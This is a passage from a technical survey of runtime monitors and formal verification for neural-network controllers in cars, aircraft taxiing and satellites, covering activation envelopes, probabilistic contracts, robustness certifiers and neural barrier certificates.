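| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | about 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | about 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | about 16% |

Widening the envelope makes each alarm more informative, but the monitor then misses about five out of six errors. A similar monitor for stop signs needed a wider envelope. It raised an alarm on 32.9% of images with exact matching, but on only 4.6% when three positions were allowed to differ. The network was wrong on more than half of the images that still raised an alarm.

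*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) records the range of each neuron's values. In a small example, four training images of one class give two neurons the values (0.3, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.4, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The envelope is the smallest box around these points, from 0.3 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. If the network assigns this class to a new image, the monitor accepts the values (0.45, 0.47) but raises an alarm for (0.1, 0.47), because 0.1 is outside the first neuron's range.

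A single box can contain large empty areas if the training points form separate groups. The method therefore clusters the points and draws a box around each cluster. The monitor accepts an image if its values lie in any box for the predicted class.

To test this, Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and treated the others as unknown. Their monitor is fast because checking a box takes two comparisons per neuron. It processed 10,000 digit images in about 2 seconds while monitoring four layers. The on-off monitor took 17 seconds for one layer and ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons. More complex shapes, which also limit how pairs of neurons vary together, took 121 seconds and performed worse than plain boxes on four layers.

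The boxes raised false alarms. Adding the test images of the known classes to the envelope necessarily removed these alarms, because the envelope then contained those images. More usefully, the larger envelope often detected almost as many images from unknown classes as the original.

### Widening the envelope with proved bounds

Small changes in lighting can push a neuron just outside its recorded range. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) observed this when testing monitors on a laboratory race track, and considers a 1% false-alarm rate unacceptable for autonomous driving. At ten pictures per second, that rate would average one false alarm every ten seconds.

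Cheng's method uses bound propagation while building the envelope. For each training image, it computes bounds on the monitored neurons that hold for any change of up to Δ in the input, then adds the whole interval to the envelope instead of a single value.

For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) from two pixels, and a training image has x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3. The neuron's value is 0.9. If each pixel can change by up to 0.05, the value can be as low as 2 · 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.75 and as high as 2 · 0.65 − 0.25 = 1.05. The method records this interval. For an on-off monitor, it records both "on" and "off" whenever the interval includes the switching point.

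This guarantees that no image within Δ of a training image can trigger the monitor, which rules out one kind of false alarm. The designer can also apply the changes at an intermediate layer, and Δ then measures the distance between values at that layer.

Loose bounds preserve this guarantee but make the envelope larger than necessary, so the monitor misses more unfamiliar images. Cheng's implementation used interval arithmetic. CROWN's backward pass should give a smaller envelope with the same guarantee, but constructing it would take more computation.

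On the race track, the best ordinary monitor raised false alarms on 0.62% of images. Widening its envelope cut this to 0.125%, or one false alarm every 80 seconds at ten images per second. The monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. Cheng calls this evaluation preliminary. He also found that some other monitors with no false alarms hardly ever raised a warning.

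### Verifying the later layers over the envelope

An alarm from an activation envelope means only that an image is unfamiliar. The envelope becomes more useful when it also serves as a verified region. The designer splits the network at the monitored layer, so that the early layers turn the picture into neuron values v and the later layers turn v into the output. For an envelope E, the verifier then tries to prove:

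for every v in E, the output of the later layers is acceptable.

This gives a contract for the later layers under the assumption that v lies in E, which the monitor checks for every picture. The verifier analyses only those layers, over a box with perhaps a few dozen sides, so it never has to handle pixels.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues applied this idea to a network developed by Audi, which uses camera images to propose the next point and direction for a car to follow. They wanted to prove claims such as "if the road bends to the right, the network never suggests steering far to the left". The network's suggestion is numeric, but "the road bends to the right" describes an image, so they trained a second network to recognise right-hand bends from the same neuron values v. The verifier searches the envelope for a v that the second network classifies as a right-hand bend and for which the first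 network suggests steering far to the left.

A made-up example shows how this works. Suppose v consists of two values, a and b, which both grow as the road bends further right. The steering output is

s = 2a − b − 2,

where negative values mean left and positive values mean right. In training, both a and b ranged from 0 to 4. The second network reports a right-hand bend whenever a ≥ 3.

Over the part of the box with a ≥ 3, the lowest steering output is 2 · 3 − 4 − 2 = 0. So the later layers never steer left on a reported right-hand bend. They might still steer straight ahead, because the box contains the point a = 3, b = 4. If b never exceeded a by more than 0.5 in training, the designer can add this limit to the envelope. The steering output is then at least

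2a − (a + 0.5) − 2 = a − 2.5 ≥ 0.5,

which rules out driving straight ahead. In return, the monitor has to check b − a as well as a and b.

Cheng and colleagues found in their study of Audi's network that plain boxes were often too loose, so in some cases they recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons. They proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right, but couldn't prove that it never suggests driving straight ahead in that case. They suspect that the network itself was the cause.

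The second network can also miss some right-hand bends, which the proof then does not cover. Let γ be the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the second network misses it. The claim about bends then holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that the first network behaves safely on the training images the second one misses. The second network was useless for some properties. When Cheng and colleagues trained it to detect traffic in neighbouring lanes, it did little better than chance, probably because the steering network had already discarded that information by the later layers.

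The system could also test the contract's conclusion directly, because it has both networks' outputs at run time. If the second network reports a right-hand bend and the first steers far left, the monitor can raise an alarm without any proof. As with the toy car's action check, the proof shows in advance that this alarm will never occur inside the envelope.

### Familiar values from a misread scene

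Suppose the road bends left, but old tyre marks curve to the right and produce a = b = 3. Both values lie in the envelope. The second network reports a right-hand bend, the steering output is 1, and the car turns right and leaves the road. The contract still holds, because it relates the neuron values to the output and not to the road.

This is the same problem as the toy car at 0.4 whose sensor reported 2.4, but with a camera. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a different kind of input can still produce values inside the envelope, although values outside it are certainly new. This can happen often. In the digit experiment, even the strictest on-off monitor raised no warning on about 31% of the network's errors.

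A monitor for ordinary software can often read the quantity it needs to check, but a monitor for a car's camera network can't, because the car has no ground truth for the scene in front of it. The 2023 tutorial lists some indirect methods, such as comparing the network's output with another sensor, physical laws or earlier images. Comparing images over time adds delay. At ten images per second, a monitor that waits for five more images takes another half second, during which a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 15 metres.

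An envelope's performance on the road is also hard to predict, because unfamiliar scenes are by definition missing from the data. Cheng and colleagues criticise the lack of a rigorous method for designing and validating such monitors, and cite their own demonstration as a bad example. Its only unfamiliar images were of clothes, and a monitor that can tell clothes from digits may still fail to flag a badly written 4.

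### Starting from what the aircraft can tolerate

The taxiway monitor of Păsăreanu and colleagues needs no description of valid images, because its condition comes from the controller and the aircraft.

Their smallest model divides the taxiway into three bands. The centre band reaches 2.7 metres to either side of the line, and the outer bands extend to 8 metres. The model also classes the aircraft's heading as left, straight or right. At each step the network estimates the band and the heading, and the controller uses these estimates to turn left, turn right or go straight.

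The algorithm first finds every way in which wrong estimates can lead to an error. It then works backwards and also counts as an error any state that leads to one before the next estimate arrives, because no estimate can prevent that error. The monitor receives only the estimates, and several true positions may fit the same sequence of estimates, so the algorithm next groups those positions and counts a whole group as an error if any member is one. The sequences that never reach an error make up the monitor's condition, called the *weakest assumption*.

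Suppose the aircraft starts in the centre, heading straight, and the network places it in the left band, heading right. Both parts of the estimate are wrong, but the controller steers straight, as it would have with the correct estimate. The assumption allows this mistake any number of times.

Suppose the network estimates that the aircraft is in the left band, heading straight. The controller turns right, which takes the aircraft into the right band, heading right. Only a left turn can then keep it safe, so the assumption allows only the three estimates at the next step that make the controller turn left.

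The monitor follows these rules without measuring the aircraft's position. The model has a known starting point and a fixed response to each command, so the sequence of estimates determines where the aircraft should be. The number of states in the assumption is consistent with the monitor tracking the aircraft this way. The smallest model has nine combinations of band and heading, two of which the aircraft can never reach, and its assumption has seven states. The model with 101 bands has 303 combinations, and its assumption has 301 states and took 82 seconds to compute.

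Dead reckoning depends on an accurate motion model. If wind or a wet surface makes the aircraft move differently than the model predicts, the position the monitor computes drifts from the actual one. The monitor can then reject a harmless estimate or accept a dangerous one.

### Turning the assumption into tests

Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed a version of the assumption that includes the true positions. It gives a separate requirement for each position. If the aircraft is in the right band and heading right, for example, the estimate must be one of these:

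- right band, heading right
- right band, heading straight
- centre band, heading right

All three make the controller turn left, but an ordinary accuracy test would accept only the first. A tester with labelled images can check these requirements one image at a time, and a perception system that always meets them also satisfies the full assumption. The project's industrial partner uses the requirements to help define what the network must do. Using them in training remains future work.

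During taxiing, a monitor can check only the version based on sequences of estimates, unless another sensor supplies the true position.

Păsăreanu and colleagues measured this network's errors on 11,108 images. In their published model, the network recognises the centre band 96% of the time, but when the aircraft is in the left band, it reports the centre 68% of the time. Many of these errors are harmless. For example, if the aircraft is heading straight in the left band and the network reports that it is heading straight in the centre band, the controller keeps the aircraft parallel to the line. Other errors are dangerous and set off the alarm. In the model, an alarm ends the run, so a real aircraft would need a safe way to stop.

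### Estimating whether the assumptions hold

Some assumptions have no direct check, but the confidence-composition method of Ruchkin and colleagues can still estimate how likely they are to hold. Suppose a system is safe if assumptions A₁ and A₂ both hold, and two monitors estimate their probabilities as M₁ and M₂. The simplest way to combine the estimates is to multiply:

M = M₁ · M₂.

If the toy car is in its verified region with probability 0.95 and its motors behave as modeled with probability 0.9, the combined confidence is 0.855. When either assumption alone is enough for safety, as with two redundant sensors, the combined confidence is M₁ + M₂ − M₁M₂.

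Multiplying the two estimates is exactly right only if both are correct and the assumptions are independent. The product is too low if the same cause tends to break both assumptions, and too high if they tend to fail at different times.

The individual estimates also have to match observed frequencies, so Ruchkin and colleagues calibrate each monitor on separate data. They then prove a limit on the average calibration error of the product. If e₁ and e₂ are the largest calibration errors of the two monitors, the limit is

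max(4e₁e₂, √(Var M₁ · Var M₂) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂).

For example, if both errors are 0.05 and both variances are 0.04, the average error of the product is at most about 0.14. The theorem requires the two assumptions to be independent given the combined confidence. It also requires that the combined confidence add no information about an assumption beyond what that assumption's monitor provides. Finally, knowing the combined confidence must not increase either monitor's variance. Ruchkin and colleagues say that this variance condition is hard to prove, but it held in all their experiments.

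For safety, overconfidence is the more serious error. Under similar conditions, if the product is x, the probability that both assumptions hold is at least (x − e₁)(x − e₂), as long as x is larger than both errors, e₁ and e₂. If both errors are 0.05, a combined confidence of 0.9 guarantees only that this probability is at least 0.85 · 0.85, or about 0.72.

The analysis so far covers only whether the assumptions hold, but the user wants to know whether the system is safe. A system can break an assumption and still be safe, and a low confidence is then misleading. The full bound on the calibration error therefore adds two terms: the probability that a run is safe but not covered by the model, and the probability that a run is safe but breaks the assumptions.

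### A car on a hill and an underwater vehicle

The first case study is the mountain car, a standard test problem in which a weak car must build up speed by rolling back and forth between two hills. A run is safe if the car reaches the top within 110 steps. The first assumption is that the starting position and the sensor errors lie in a set for which verification succeeded. The second is that the car moves as the model predicts, on the less steep of two possible hills. The data came from 2,002 simulated runs.

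The second case study is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from it for the next 30 seconds. The first assumption limits the vehicle's position and heading, and the second again concerns its motion. On average, a fin got stuck in a third of the 194 runs, which limited how sharply the vehicle could turn.

The table shows how well each method predicted safety. The calibration error is the average gap between a method's confidence and the actual frequency of safe outcomes. The ranking score is the probability that a randomly chosen safe moment received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

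| Method | Car: calibration error | Car: ranking score | Vehicle: calibration error | Vehicle: ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.70 | 0.111 | 0.80 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.67 | 0.239 | 0.66 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.78 | 0.107 | 0.82 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.74 | 0.188 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | 0.76 | 0.079 | 0.83 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.328 | 0.76 | 0.140 | 0.92 |

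In both studies, multiplying the two monitors' outputs worked better than using either monitor alone. Logistic regression and the Bayesian estimate sometimes did better than the product, but they need data from running both monitors together. The product does not need such data, so separate teams could develop the monitors.

The assumptions were more informative for the underwater vehicle, which stayed safe only 6% of the time when they failed, compared with 18% for the car.

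The product was still overconfident in places. When Ruchkin and colleagues sorted the predictions into ten bands by confidence, the worst band was too optimistic by about 0.18 in each study. Penalising overconfidence more heavily during calibration removed the problem for the underwater vehicle but made almost no difference for the car.

The proof still guarantees that the system is safe if the assumptions hold, but a monitor that outputs 0.9 no longer establishes that they do. Even with perfect calibration, about one in ten such outputs would precede a violation. The output can help decide when to slow down or ask for help, but it can't replace the input check that the proof requires.

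### Contracts that hold with a stated probability

Confidence composition estimates the risk at each moment, whereas a *probabilistic contract* is a claim about the system's runs in general, for example that the guarantee holds in at least 99% of them. If the evidence comes from tests, the claim also needs a confidence level, because the results might be due to chance. For instance, if a component passes all of 1,000 random tests, we can be 99.9% confident that it succeeds in at least 99.3% of cases.

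Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, built a tool that combines such contracts. Each can rest on simulation tests, on a proof in the proof checker Lean, or on a stated assumption, such as a manufacturer's guarantee. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, at confidence levels c₁ and c₂, the tool concludes that both hold together with a probability of at least

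p₁ + p₂ − 1, at confidence c₁c₂.

Unlike the product rule, this bound doesn't require the failures to be independent. It assumes only that the evidence for each contract was gathered independently. For the probabilities of 0.95 and 0.9 in the earlier example, it gives 0.85 instead of 0.855. The guarantee weakens as the number of contracts grows. Ten contracts that each hold with a probability of 0.99 give only 0.9 together.

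Vin and colleagues' main example is an emergency braking system that measures the distance to the car in front with a radar, a laser and a camera network, and uses the median of the three measurements. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, two of the three measurements are accurate, so the median is accurate too, whatever the camera network outputs. The researchers prove this part and run simulations only for the remaining conditions. For the same amount of computation, this gave a stronger guarantee than testing the whole system at once.

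I find this the most convincing way to include a camera network in a safety argument, but it works because two other sensors can outvote the network. In rain, the argument depends on tests again, and the quality of the simulator limits how good those tests can be.

A well-tested probability can become outdated when the surroundings change. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, address this for a mountain car that estimates its position from camera images. They divide the car's states into small cells and count how often each size of estimation error occurs in each cell. Because the data are limited, they replace each frequency with an interval that probably contains the true one. A model checker then computes the lowest probability that the car reaches its goal for any frequencies within these intervals.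 The result is a lower bound on the success probability that holds with a stated confidence, such as "with 95% confidence, the car succeeds in at least 90% of runs".

For a new environment, engineers collect new runs and compute the probability that the new error frequencies still lie within the old intervals. Wider intervals are more likely to remain valid, but they lower the success rate that the model checker can guarantee. The comparison needs the car's true positions, so engineers have to do it before deployment and can't use it as a runtime monitor.

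The theorem behind the comparison uses the probability of still being valid for the cell where it is lowest. Cells with little data make this probability very low, so Peper and colleagues use the median over all cells instead. In their experiments, the median distinguished familiar environments from changed ones. However, it can stay high when the camera network has become unreliable in almost half of the cells, and those may be the cells where the car most needs an accurate estimate.

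## Computing or applying bounds during operation

Most of the designs so far run the verifier before the car starts driving. While the car is moving, bounds are useful for outputs that the monitor doesn't have, such as the one the network would have produced if the sensor reading had been slightly different, or the one it will produce a second from now. The monitor already has the output for the current reading, so it doesn't need a bound to decide whether that output is safe.

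### Stored bounds, a single constant and fresh bounds

The designer can compute a bound beforehand and store it, like the limits −0.4p + 0.2 ≤ v ≤ 0 for the toy car between 0.5 and 3. This takes almost no computation at run time, but the bound applies only inside its box.

Another option is to compute beforehand a single limit on how fast the output can change. The toy network's output never changes by more than 0.5 per unit of p. Suppose the sensor reads 2, can be wrong by up to 0.2, and the network outputs −0.5. The output for the true position would differ by at most 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so it would be between −0.6 and −0.4. The same calculation works for any reading, inside or outside the box.

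The monitor can also compute a new bound around the current state. Suppose the car is at 5, outside the stored box, and wind can shift it by up to 0.1 in each step. The network outputs −2, so the next position is between 2.9 and 3.1. On that interval the network's only neuron is on, so bound propagation is exact and gives p + g(p) = 0.5p + 0.5. Including the wind in the second step, the car will be between 1.85 and 2.15 two steps from now.

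Bounds computed during operation are usually tighter than stored ones because they cover smaller input boxes. For p from 0.8 to 1.2, the newly computed lower bound on velocity is −0.25p + 0.2, which is −0.05 at p = 1, compared with −0.2 for the stored bound.

| | Stored bound | Single constant | Fresh bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | The verified region | All inputs, for changes up to a chosen size | A small region around the current state |
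| Work at each step | A few comparisons | A few multiplications and comparisons | At least one pass of bound propagation |
| Code that must work on board | The comparisons | The comparisons | The whole bound computation |
| When a failed check comes to light | Before deployment | During operation | During operation |

All three need a sound method for computing the bound. For the first two, that method can run for days on a large computer, but a fresh bound must be computed correctly and on time by the car's own computer. The designer also can't be sure before the trip that every fresh check will succeed.

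### A certifier with its own proof

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) applies the single-constant approach to image classifiers, which score every class and pick the one with the highest score. The output for an image is *robust* at a given distance if the network picks the same class for every input within that distance of the image. The distance is the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes, so a distance of 0.3 allows one pixel to change by 0.3, or all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit to change by about 0.01 each.

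The certifier checks how far the winning class leads each rival. Suppose the lead is 3.0 and can change by at most 10 per unit of input change. If the input may change by 0.2, the lead can shrink by at most 10 × 0.2 = 2.0, so the same class still wins and the certifier accepts the output. If the input may change by 0.3, the lead could shrink to zero, so the certifier rejects the output.

The test must hold for every competing class, using that class's own rate. A class that trails by 4.0 but has a rate of 25 would block the certificate, because 25 × 0.2 = 5.0, which is more than 4.0. An output that is denied a certificate may still be robust, since the rates are only upper limits.

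To find the rates, the certifier bounds how much each layer can enlarge a change in the input. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies ReLU, except the last, which only multiplies. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so only the matrices can enlarge the change. A matrix's *operator norm* is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. The rate for two classes is the product of the operator norms of all the matrices but the last, times the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last matrix. For example, if the earlier matrices have operator norms of 2 and 2.5, and that length is 2, the rate is 10.

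This product can be far too high because it assumes that every layer stretches the same change as much as it can. For the twin neurons, whose output is always 0, it gives a rate of 2. The method therefore suits networks trained to have low rates. Tobler and colleagues trained theirs this way, using a method by Leino and colleagues.

The operator norm is also hard to compute safely. The usual algorithm, power iteration, approaches it from below, so stopping early gives a rate that is too low and certificates that may be false. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches it from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM. It then takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and takes further square roots to undo the repeated squaring. For a matrix that stretches one direction by 3 and a perpendicular one by 4, the true norm is 4, and the estimates after zero,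 one and two rounds are 5, 4.28 and 4.05.

They wrote the computation of the rates and the check on each output in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks code against its specification. Dafny proved that every output the check accepts is robust in the sense defined above. The proof assumes a few standard theorems about matrices and vectors.

The results for three image datasets are below. "Certified" is the share of 10,000 test images for which the certifier accepted the output, and "certified and correct" is the share for which the output was also correct.

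| Images | Hidden neurons | Allowed change | Time to compute rates | Certified | Certified and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,024 in 8 layers | 0.3 | 17 minutes | 95.74% | 95.40% |
| Clothes (Fashion MNIST) | 1,664 in 12 layers | 0.25 | 20 minutes | 83.65% | 79.54% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,536 in 8 layers | 0.141 | 19 hours | 46.12% | 35.95% |

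Once the rates are available, checking one output takes about 8 milliseconds on a laptop, regardless of the network's size. That time includes reading and printing text, so a version built into a controller could be faster. For the digits, attacks on the network showed that the true robust share was at most 1.72 percentage points above the certified share, so these rates were not very loose.

The last two columns show that a certificate is limited evidence of correctness. More than a fifth of the certified answers for the colour photographs were wrong, and the network would have made the same mistakes if the pictures had changed slightly.

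### Faults in an earlier certifier

Leino and colleagues published a certifier without a machine-checked proof, and Tobler and colleagues later found three ways to make it accept non-robust outputs.

The first fault was in the code for power iteration, which added a small number before each division to avoid dividing by zero. For layers with small weights, this made the rates too low. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary digit network and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled them in the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust to a change of 1.58. For 8,682 of the images reported as robust, Tobler and colleagues constructed a change within that limit that altered the network's answer.

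The second fault was that if all the scores were equal, the certifier accepted the output for a change of any size, although a tie is the most fragile output. An attacker who knows the network can search for an input that produces a tie. The third fault was that rounding could turn a tiny rate into zero.

Someone could publish a network that exploits the first fault, and buyers who ran the certifier themselves would believe the network was robust. A monitor's check may be a few lines long and still depend on a constant from much longer code. That seems a good reason to verify both the check and the longer code, as Tobler and colleagues did.

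Their certifier accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, the constants that a layer adds after multiplying. Even the toy car's network has a bias term, the −1 in p − 1. They expect adding support for biases to be straightforward.

### What a robustness certificate adds to a safety proof

When a network picks from a list of actions, a certificate can show that its choice is safe despite a small sensor error. Suppose a verifier has already proved that a car's network chooses a safe action for every exact state in some region. The car's true state x is in that region, but the network receives a reading m within distance 0.2 of x. If a certifier shows that the network chooses the same action for every input within 0.2 of m, then the network would also choose that action at x, so the action is safe.

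Without the certificate, the proof about exact states doesn't apply, because the network received an inexact sensor reading instead of x. The designer could include the sensor error in the original proof, but this gives the verifier a larger problem, and the proof fails if the network is fragile anywhere in the region. The certifier only has to succeed at the states the car visits. It still needs a limit on the sensor error, in the same units of distance, and a fallback for outputs it cannot certify.

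### Bounds around an uncertain reading

*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) runs bound propagation at every decision. Its networks score each action by its expected long-term reward. The true state lies in a box around the sensor reading, so the method computes a lower bound on each action's score over that box and picks the action with the highest lower bound.

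For example, suppose "continue" scores 6 and "brake" scores 5 at the reading, but within the box the score for "continue" can fall to 1 and the score for "brake" can fall to 4. The ordinary network continues, while the method brakes. The method always produces an action, unlike a certifier that refuses an output.

The bounds come from Fast-Lin, a simpler relative of CROWN that bounds each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. In a cart-pole balancing test, sensor errors of up to 0.075, chosen to mislead the network, cut the average reward from 200 to 105. With bounds that allowed for errors of up to 0.1, the average reward returned to 200.

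A box that is too large makes the vehicle overly cautious. When Everett and colleagues raised the assumed position error to 2.0 in a simulation with another moving vehicle, their vehicle moved away from the other one and never reached its goal. This may be partly because very cautious actions lead to states unlike the training data, where the scores are unreliable. The bounds on the scores are correct, but a high score does not prove that an action is safe, so this method would still need an action check.

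Using the bounds added little delay. On one desktop processor, a decision in the pole task took 0.68 milliseconds on average with bounds and 0.24 without. For the vehicle, whose network has two layers of 64 neurons, a decision took 1.85 milliseconds with bounds and 0.30 without.

### Bounds along a planned path

In *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) compute bounds to plan further ahead. Their controller plans a path together with a *tube*, a set around the path that provably contains the system's state despite disturbances. To plan quickly, it linearly approximates the equations of motion near the path and must bound the resulting error. The equations can be a neural network trained to model the system's motion, in which case CROWN provides the bound.

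For example, the toy network follows the line −0.5p + 0.5 at p = 1.1. For p from 0.8 to 1.2, CROWN gives the lower bound −0.25p + 0.2. Subtracting the line from this bound leaves 0.25p − 0.3, which is never below −0.1 in that range. The line itself is one of CROWN's upper bounds, so the error from approximating the network with the line is between −0.1 and 0.

The error bound must hold throughout the tube, and the tube's width depends on the error bound, so the solver alternates between the two. The guarantee applies to a plan that satisfies both conditions at once.

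On a graphics processor, the solver computed a complete plan in as little as 15 milliseconds. Fang and colleagues tested it on systems with up to 168 state variables, although some experiments needed a data-centre processor.

They also compared fresh bounds with a stored one on a satellite whose equations are known. Here their method uses interval arithmetic on the equations instead of CROWN. The stored bound covered the whole range of states and took more than seven minutes to compute. Tubes with fresh bounds were on average 20% narrower than tubes with the stored bound, and only 4% wider than tubes that ignored the error and so had no guarantee. The stored bound was quicker to apply, at 0.14 milliseconds compared with 0.36, but both times are tiny compared with the planning time.

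*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes a way to chain such bounds over many steps. It requires CROWN's lower and upper bounds to have the same slope. For the toy network between 0.8 and 1.2, this gives

v = −0.25p + c, with c between 0.2 and 0.25.

The next position is then 0.75p + c. Because the formula still contains p, the calculation for the following step can use the relation between the two positions instead of starting again from a plain interval.

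### Checking a neural certificate on the way

Some designers train a second network to serve as a *barrier function*, which can be used to show that a system is safe. A barrier function B assigns every state a number that is negative in all unsafe states and zero or more in all starting states. A third condition limits how fast B can fall as the system moves, and this limit shrinks to zero as B approaches zero. If all three conditions hold wherever they are required, B never becomes negative, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. For a toy car that updates its velocity continuously, B(p) = p − 0.5 is a barrier function for starting positions of at least 0.5.

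A trained barrier function is a *neural certificate*, and it is a proof only once its conditions are verified. Verifying them for every state can take too long. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, instead verify them during operation, only for states the system could soon reach.

At each observation, the monitor computes a region that contains every state reachable within a chosen time. It computes this region using only the equations of motion and the limits on the controller's commands, such as maximum thrust, without using the controller itself. A verifier then checks the barrier conditions throughout the region, and the monitor issues a warning if they fail anywhere in it.

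For ReLU networks, the check can skip most of the region:

- The monitor expands the region step by step, and if no unsafe state turns up, it has nothing more to do.
- If one does, a binary search between the current state and the unsafe state finds a point where B = 0.
- Around that point, the same neurons stay on and B is linear, so the conditions become a set of linear inequalities, which the monitor checks.
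- It then moves on to neighbouring pieces, where one neuron has switched, and continues along the boundary as far as the region extends.

This check doesn't use bound propagation, but the general method works with other verifiers. The proof of its guarantee requires only that a "yes" from the verifier is correct. A sound but incomplete verifier such as CROWN could therefore be used instead, though it would produce extra warnings.

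Because the system keeps moving while the monitor computes, each check must cover more than the time the fallback needs, for instance to stop a vehicle. If that time is h and observations are ε apart, the monitor has to look ahead by 2ε + h and finish within ε. One ε passes while the check runs, and the result must then hold for another ε until the next result arrives. With observations every 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 2 seconds, each check must cover 2.2 seconds.

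If every check finishes in time and there is no warning at time t, the barrier conditions are guaranteed to hold on the system's path up to t + h. The designer has to verify the first ε + h seconds before the system starts. The guarantee extends only h seconds ahead, whereas a proof over the whole state space would cover a trip of any length. This may be enough for a car that can stop within h seconds, but a system with no safe resting state would need more.

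### The satellite study

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite that approaches another one and must stay within its line of sight. The state has three variables for relative position and three for relative velocity, and the controller acts every 0.1 seconds. They ran 323 simulations from random starting states with four barrier functions of different sizes, and also tried to verify each function beforehand. The table gives the number of runs in which the monitor issued a warning.

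| Barrier function | Verification beforehand | Warnings, looking 4 s ahead | 12 s ahead | 20 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | valid, after 50 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 | valid, after 253 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 | no answer after 2 hours | 5 | 63 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 | invalid, after 6 seconds | 5 | 68 | 181 |

The monitor never warned about the two valid functions. It found faults in the third function, which the ordinary verifier could not verify or refute in two hours. It rarely found faults with a short lookahead, because the region was too small to reach the parts of the boundary where the conditions fail.

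A warning means only that the conditions fail somewhere in the region, so the satellite may not have been about to leave its corridor. Henzinger and colleagues point out that a faulty certificate can still be good enough for part of the state space. Looking further ahead also enlarges the region to include states that the satellite would never visit, so some of the extra warnings were probably unnecessary.

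The theorem requires every check to finish within the 100 milliseconds available. The checks took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, which doesn't establish that they all meet this limit. Near the boundary, the monitor may have to check many linear pieces, which the paper acknowledges could be too slow for real-time use. A late warning also does the most harm there, because the fallback has the least room. The paper suggests starting each check on a separate processor thread and looking further ahead to make up for the extra delay.

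*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) describes an earlier method that needs less computation at each step but gives no such guarantee. It treats the equations of motion as unknown and tests the conditions only at the states the monitor observes. The monitor estimates how fast B is falling from two successive observations. If B drops from 0.30 to 0.25 in 0.1 seconds, it is falling at a rate of 0.5 per second. The condition allows a rate of at most 0.30 at that point, so the monitor reports a violation. The report comes one observation late, and the monitor does not check the states between observations. A second monitor estimates how much time remains before a violation. The paper uses both monitors mainly to collect examples for retraining the controller and the certificate, where missing some violations matters less.

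### Carrying an interval forward

All of these methods need the current state, or at least a box that contains it. Sensors often don't measure every variable. For example, a car may measure its distance to the car in front but not that car's acceleration. An *interval observer* keeps a lower and an upper estimate of every variable and updates both continuously, so that the true value always lies between them.

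*Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems* constructs an interval observer, which estimates lower and upper bounds on a system's state as it runs, for systems that contain a neural network. It builds two auxiliary networks from the original, one for each bound, by separating the positive weights from the negative ones. Together they carry out interval arithmetic through the layers, which works for ReLU, tanh and other activation functions that never decrease.

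Interval arithmetic alone would soon make the estimates useless. If the toy car is between 2.0 and 2.4, the network's velocity is between −0.7 and −0.5, so interval arithmetic puts the next position between 1.3 and 1.9. The interval's width has grown from 0.4 to 0.6, although the true range has shrunk to between 1.5 and 1.7. After a few more steps, the lower estimate would be behind the wall.

The observer uses measurements to counteract this. It predicts the sensor readings from each estimate and corrects the estimate in proportion to the difference between the predicted and actual readings. The correction factors, called *gains*, must never push the lower estimate above the true value or the upper estimate below it, and they must keep the gap between the estimates bounded. The designer expresses both requirements as linear inequalities and solves them beforehand.

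If the network receives only measured quantities, both auxiliary networks get the same exact values, and the gap no longer grows through those inputs. The inequalities for the gains then don't involve the network, so its size doesn't affect the design. During operation, the observer only has to evaluate the two auxiliary networks and a few further equations.

The paper tests this on a simulated cruise control with six state variables and a small network that sets the car's acceleration. The sensors measure the car's speed and its distance and speed relative to the car in front. The observer also uses the known limits on the front car's acceleration command, −3 and 2 metres per second squared. Over 100 seconds, the positions, speeds and accelerations of both cars stayed within the estimates.

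The equations assume exact measurements, so a designer with a noisy sensor would have to extend the method to allow for the error. The estimates also describe only the present, but they could still provide the starting box for other checks. For instance, an input check could require the whole box, not just a single reading, to lie in the verified region.

### What fits into a control cycle

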